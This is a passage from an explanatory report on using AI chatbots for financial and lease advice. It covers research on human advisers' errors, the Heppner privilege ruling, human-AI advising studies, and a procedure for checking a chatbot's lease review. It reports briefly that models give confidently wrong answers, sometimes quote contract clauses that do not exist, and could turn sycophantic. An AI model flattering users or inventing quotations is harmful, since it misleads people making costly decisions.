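Some evidence suggests that people overlook many errors. Only 9% of the chatbot users in the NerdWallet poll reported receiving inaccurate information, while 57% of the answers in Saturn's test were wrong or incomplete. Saturn marked strictly, and ordinary users probably ask easier questions, but the gap is still striking because someone who has asked a chatbot about money many times has had many chances to receive a wrong answer.

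Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, caught an error of this kind. Michigan Public reports that an AI model confidently told her to set up her business as an S corporation, which has certain tax advantages, but recommended a different type of company after she gave it more information. Harrison says that without her background knowledge she would have come away with the wrong answer. A client without that knowledge might have registered the wrong type of company without knowing there was anything to complain about.

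Some errors stay hidden for years. Live Science gives the example of Suzy, who follows a chatbot's retirement plan that does not account for her spouse's poor health or a later rise in her Medicare premiums. She may never learn that a better plan was available.

Missed flaws are especially unlikely to appear in surveys or court records. If a chatbot overlooks clause 14 of a lease and the tenant has to pay the remaining rent, he may blame the landlord or himself, because the chatbot told him nothing false about the clause. Good outcomes are just as hard to see, because a tenant who negotiates the clause away after the chatbot finds it has no loss to report or sue over.

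Anthropic suggests interviewing users some time after they receive guidance, which would show more about what they did and how it turned out. To estimate an error rate, researchers would also need lawyers or financial planners to check a random sample of the original conversations, including those with satisfied users.

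## The place of AI feedback beside professional advice

The value of AI feedback depends partly on how good human advice is and how many people get any. A tenant's real alternatives to a chatbot may be a hurried lawyer, a well-meaning uncle or signing the lease unread, rather than an ideal adviser who knows the law, understands the client and has nothing to sell.

### Advisers' own errors

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) had trained auditors present different portfolios to financial advisers. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that was profitable for advisers, such as chasing funds with high past returns. Others conflicted with the advisers' interests, such as a portfolio of index funds with very low fees. The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often encouraged the profitable ones. They also pushed actively managed funds with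 higher fees, even on clients who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio.

In that last case, the advisers found fault with a sound investment. Chatbots do this too, for instance when they have stored a user's preference for severe feedback, but these advisers had a financial reason.

Other advisers give bad advice because they believe it. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, compared Canadian advisers' own portfolios with their clients'. Most of the advisers invested their own money the same way they advised their clients to. They traded often, chased past returns, bought expensive funds and diversified too little, and they kept doing so after they left the industry. If they had known that their recommendations were poor, they would presumably have invested differently.

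An earlier draft, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018), covers 3,276 advisers and about 488,000 clients at two firms between 1999 and 2013. The advisers' funds charged an average of 2.43% a year and the clients' funds 2.36%. After costs, both groups earned about three percentage points a year less than passive benchmarks with similar risk. If such a benchmark returned 5% a year, the couple would have about $89,000 after 20 years instead of $159,000.

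The clients' portfolios also depended more on who their adviser was than on the clients' own age, income, risk tolerance and financial knowledge. To check that the advisers caused this, the researchers looked at clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died or retired. These advisers based portfolios largely on their own beliefs, so human advisers can also ignore much of what makes a client different, as GPT-4o did when it based its portfolios mostly on one fact about the client.

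These advisers sold funds on commission and had no legal duty to put their clients' interests first, and the data end in 2013. Linnainmaa and his co-authors warn that advisers elsewhere may behave differently and that conflicts of interest may still matter for some. One co-author also received funding from Canadian financial firms, which would probably prefer a finding that their advisers are sincere. The results are a poor guide to a planner who charges by the hour today, but they give the couple good reason to ask any adviser how they are paid and how they invest their own money.

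### People who have no adviser

The same draft cites a 2013 US survey in which nearly 40 million households, about a third of the country's total, had received advice from a financial planner or broker. For the rest, the alternatives to a chatbot are relatives, websites and guesswork.

Some people also tell a professional less than they would tell a chatbot. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang on what people will disclose. Participants rated human advisers as more competent than AI. They were willing to tell a human adviser about money problems caused by a medical emergency, but less willing if the cause was frivolous spending. If the baker hides $15,000 of credit card debt out of embarrassment, even an excellent planner will misjudge how long her savings will last.

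AI advice can be worse than no advice, though. In the Kenyan trial, access to an AI assistant left the weaker businesses worse off. A person without an adviser has the most to gain from good feedback, but also has nobody to catch the model's mistakes.

### What a professional adds besides accuracy

Even if a chatbot found as many flaws as a lawyer, the lawyer would offer several other things.

A lawyer owes the client a duty of loyalty, and a regulator can discipline her for breaking it. Financial advisers' duties vary more. The Canadian advisers only had to deal fairly with clients and recommend suitable investments, which did not stop them from recommending expensive funds. The couple should therefore ask whether an adviser has a legal duty to put their interests first.

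A client can also seek compensation for negligent advice. If a lawyer overlooks clause 14 and the tenant has to pay $19,200, he may have a claim against her. Solicitors in England and Wales must carry insurance for such claims, but most US states do not require lawyers to. In the UK, clients of authorised financial advisers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. It is far less clear what a tenant could recover from an AI company.

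A good professional asks about things the client has not mentioned. If a tenant asks only whether the rent is fair, a lawyer might ask how long he expects to stay. A chatbot can ask this too, but it often answers without asking.

A professional can also act on a client's behalf. A lawyer can negotiate with the landlord and represent the tenant in court, and the Canadian advisers carried out trades. An AI agent can draft or send a letter, but it can't represent the tenant in court.

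### Who may give advice

In the United States, people and firms paid to advise on securities generally have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission or a state. The states restrict the practice of law to people they have licensed or otherwise authorised. In the UK, a business generally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority to advise someone on a particular investment, but not to give general information about saving. Legal advice is less restricted in England and Wales, where the law reserves some tasks, such as conducting a court case, for authorised lawyers, but anybody may give general advice on a lease.

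Legislators wrote these rules for people and firms, and how they apply to a general chatbot is unsettled. Explaining what an index fund is would count as information almost anywhere, but telling the couple to sell their fund and buy another looks much more like regulated advice. Nippon's lawsuit raises the same question about legal advice. The insurer accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, which OpenAI disputes.

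Companies also use disclaimers to distance their chatbots from professional advice. When US prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting a qualified attorney. That exchange became evidence in a criminal case about whether conversations with a chatbot are confidential.

### Whether a court can see the chats

Conversations between a client and a lawyer are usually *privileged*, which means a court can't force either of them to reveal what they said. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a federal judge in New York decided that a defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged. The judge believed that no American court had ruled on the question before.

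Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after learning that he was a target of the investigation. He later shared the reports with his lawyers. Federal agents found about 31 of the reports when they searched his home.

Rakoff held that the documents failed at least two of the three conditions for privilege. They weren't communications with a lawyer, because Claude is not one, and they weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025 allowed the company to train on the conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. The judge found the third condition, that the purpose was to obtain legal advice, a closer question, but noted that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. If they had, Claude might arguably have counted as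 their agent. Sharing the documents with the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

A separate rule protects material that lawyers prepare for a court case. Rakoff held that it did not apply either, because Heppner had written the reports on his own initiative and they did not reveal his lawyers' strategy at the time. Rakoff disagreed with an earlier decision by another judge in the same district, who had interpreted the rule more broadly.

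The ruling does not make every AI conversation available to an opponent. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), a law firm's analysis, disputes commentary that AI use automatically waives privilege and stresses that the judge applied ordinary principles. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists a contrasting decision, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, that protected AI-assisted work for a lawsuit. It also suggests that courts may treat business tools with confidentiality guarantees differently. Providers revise their policies, so a user should check the current one.

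In 2013, the UK Supreme Court decided that the privilege for legal advice covers advice from lawyers but not tax law advice from accountants. A chatbot's advice is therefore unlikely to qualify, although English law has a broader protection for confidential documents prepared mainly for a court case.

For a tenant who has not signed yet, sharing the lease with a chatbot carries little risk, and he can remove names and addresses first. The risk is more serious once he is in a dispute. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had given up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. Graciela Dela Torre allegedly showed ChatGPT a letter from her lawyer, which could create the same problem. Anyone who already has a lawyer should check with that lawyer before discussing the case with a chatbot.

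### When a person and an AI advise together

A professional working with an AI won't necessarily do better than either would alone. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which doctors, judges and supply-chain workers often gave AI advice too little weight, which may have made their results worse than the AI's own. In another study, recruiters trusted an accurate system so much that they screened applicants less well. Other researchers found that people can improve on an AI when its explanations are clear.

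Yang and colleagues ran an experiment at a large German savings bank in 2021. The AI was a neural network that predicted whether borrowers would repay personal loans, not a chatbot. Twenty-seven bankers saw its risk ratings and made the final recommendations. They disagreed with the AI 30% of the time. Their recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

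The researchers then gave 130 customers €100 to invest in each of ten loans. The customers decided once alone and once after receiving advice. Some learned that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. Both sources were right about seven of the ten loans. Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice if a banker was involved. The difference was 21 points for the riskier loans and a statistically insignificant 9 points for the safer ones.

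The customers followed the advice about as often when they thought it came from a banker alone as when they thought it came from a banker and an AI, so they did not seem to think the two together gave better advice. In an online follow-up with 100 people, everyone received the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. The results suggest that people followed the banker because they felt more comfortable doing so, not because they expected better advice.

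This extra trust helps only if the advice is good. Customers would follow the advice in about 15 or 16 more of every 100 decisions because a banker was involved. If the advice were right in 70% of those extra decisions, customers would make about six more correct decisions overall, but if it were right in only 40%, they would make about three fewer. The customers in the experiment earned more, but Yang and colleagues warn that misplaced trust could harm people where the AI is unreliable. If a planner hands the couple a report written with AI, they should ask what she checked and changed.

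People may also like advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with about 600 participants, a quarter of whom served as advisers. The others decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, either after talking with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or without any conversation. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. The human advisers were not professionals, and how much to donate is a question of values, which people may not want an adviser to settle.

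#### Who should look first

How a person combines the two also matters. Suppose a chatbot catches 80% of flawed leases and objects to 40% of sound ones, while a lawyer catches 90% and objects to 5%. If their errors are independent, the possible arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Flawed leases caught | Sound leases that draw an objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot only | 80% | 40% |
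| Lawyer only | 90% | 5% |
| Lawyer sees the lease only if the chatbot objects | 72% | 2% |
| Both review every lease, and either can object | 98% | 43% |

These rates are invented, but the pattern is general. Paying a lawyer only when the chatbot flags a problem saves money and removes most false alarms, but it catches fewer flaws than the lawyer would alone, because she never sees the flawed leases that the chatbot fails to flag. A tenant who can afford a lawyer and has a lot at stake should not rely on the chatbot to decide whether to hire one.

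The lawyer could get most of the benefit of both reviews by reading the whole lease herself and then checking the chatbot's list. She would catch some flaws she had overlooked and dismiss most of the false alarms. If she started with the list, she might look less carefully elsewhere. In practice, the combined rate will be lower than 98% because the errors are not fully independent. For example, both may miss a trap that depends on an obscure local rule.

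### Feedback on a person's own reasoning

A chatbot can recommend a decision or comment on one that the person has already thought through. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these two kinds of help in a small study. Twenty-one people, most with investing experience, managed a pretend portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. They could choose among 31 funds on a simulated trading platform with invented news and prices for future years.

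Each participant used both versions of an assistant built on GPT-4o, in random order. One recommended funds to buy and sell. The other asked participants to write down their plan and reasons, then returned their text with comments on things like risk and overlapping investments.

| | Comments on the person's plan | Recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time on the task | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
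| Funds examined | 20 | 13 |
| Found the assistant helpful | 81% | 71% |
| Said it gave them new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Confident in their decision | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |

Participants who got comments spent twice as long and looked at more funds, but felt less confident. About 23% of their trades were not in their original plan, so the comments led to some changes. Among participants who got recommendations, 45% of trades came directly from the assistant. Portfolios became slightly more balanced across countries with comments and across industries with recommendations.

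The study is too small to show which version leads to better investments. Reicherts and colleagues recruited most participants through their own contacts and did not test the differences for statistical significance. Participants were evenly split on which version they preferred. Still, the results suggest a sensible use for each. If the couple want to test their reasoning, they could write down why they want the fund and ask for comments, and if they have no idea where to start, they could ask for recommendations.

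### How a chatbot should advise on important decisions

Developers could also change how chatbots respond by default. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the effects of advanced AI, contains draft instructions for this. It also contains several invented requests for advice, each with the reply an AI should ideally give, and compares these replies with ones from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one request, the head of an AI company is wondering whether to pause development. In another, a product manager wants to leave a job and perhaps start a business.

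The chatbots often began a detailed analysis before they knew enough about the situation. Under the draft instructions, a chatbot would first ask about missing facts. It would suggest options between yes and no, and point out when a decision should take more time or involve more people. It would disagree openly, and mention effects on others without presenting them as an answer to the question. The baker might then hear about ways to start small before she resigns, instead of only reasons for and against the bakery.

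The note presents its conclusions as very tentative, after a couple of days' work. It raises the concern that a chatbot that questions people's decisions could be annoying or preachy, and might push its own agenda. It suggests that the chatbot challenge people mainly when the stakes are high, and consider whether they would be grateful for the challenge, now or in hindsight.

This remedy has a weakness, because the instructions also tell the chatbot to hold back if it expects the user to find a point irrelevant or preachy, and a user who badly wants a flat may find any objection irrelevant. People gave the most accurate version of a chatbot lower ratings in Naveed and Fain's experiment, so a model that tries to predict what users will be grateful for could become sycophantic again. Telling a model to look for people's biases could also make it too critical, because it can suggest a bias behind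 almost any plan. Forethought did not test the draft on users, so neither its benefits nor these risks have been measured.

The advice that a model should ask questions has better support. When Bakshi and colleagues had a model ask about a client's surprising answer on risk, the client's mistake barely affected the recommendation. Even if developers haven't adopted this, a user can ask the chatbot to list the facts it needs before it gives an opinion.

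### Working through a lease

Based on these findings, the tenant can start by reading the lease and noting what worries him, so that he forms his own view before he sees the chatbot's. Then he can open a new conversation with memory turned off and paste in the lease without names or addresses.

His request should include the relevant facts but leave out what he hopes to hear. He could write that a tenant is considering this two-year lease and may have to move to another city for work after eight months, without mentioning that he loves the flat. He should then ask what other information the chatbot needs, followed by the best reasons to sign and the best reasons not to. For each reason, he should ask for the exact words of the clause and any calculation.

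Suppose an AI's reply raises four objections to a lease. The user searches the lease for each passage the reply quotes. Then he changes one relevant fact at a time and asks about each version a few times, using a new conversation each time.

| Objection | Check against the lease | Changed fact | What he does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving after eight months would cost $19,200. | Clause 14 matches, and 16 × $1,200 = $19,200. | With a cap of two months' rent, the figure falls to $2,400. | Takes it to a lawyer |
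| Schedule B is missing. | Clause 14 refers to it, and it isn't there. | With a made-up Schedule B added, the objection disappears. | Asks the landlord for it |
| The landlord can enter without notice. | The quoted words are not in the lease. | No need to test | Drops it, after reading what the lease provides about entry |
| The rent is too high. | The chatbot quotes the rent but no local prices. | At $900 a month, the objection stays the same. | Compares similar flats himself |

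The objection about rent might still be true, but he needs other evidence for it.

He can now ask a lawyer whether local law requires the landlord to look for a new tenant if a tenant leaves early, whether it limits what the landlord can claim, and whether a cap of two months' rent would be a reasonable request and how to word it. Answering these questions should take less of her time than explaining the whole lease. He should still ask what else in the lease she would change, because otherwise she might check only what the chatbot found and overlook a clause it missed.

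If he can't afford a lawyer, a tenants' organisation or free legal clinic may answer one or two specific questions. He can also ask the landlord for the cap before signing, which costs nothing and doesn't depend on how the law treats clause 14.

The evidence behind these steps is uneven:

| Step | What researchers have tested | What is still inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New conversation without memory | Remembered wishes distorted reviews of arguments and poems. | Leases suffer in the same way. |
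| Neutral wording | Users' stated wishes changed advice about jobs and investments. | Neutral wording makes a lease review more accurate. |
| Reasons for and against | In a simple text-sorting task, this had both advantages and disadvantages compared with a recommendation. | It helps a tenant decide. |
| Quotation behind each objection | Models sometimes reported clauses that weren't in the contract. | Checking quotations stops tenants from acting on false alarms. |
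| One changed fact | Researchers use this to find out what a model's answers depend on. | A tenant can learn enough from a few attempts. |
| Specific questions for a professional | No direct test | It saves money without narrowing the lawyer's review too much. |

Researchers could test the whole procedure in a fairly simple trial. They could give people leases, some with a planted flaw, teach half of the people the procedure, and let the other half use a chatbot as they normally would. They should count how many people sign a bad lease and how many refuse a good one, and record how long each person takes. The procedure might take the tenant an hour, which is reasonable when $19,200 is at stake but too long for a lease he can end with a month's notice.
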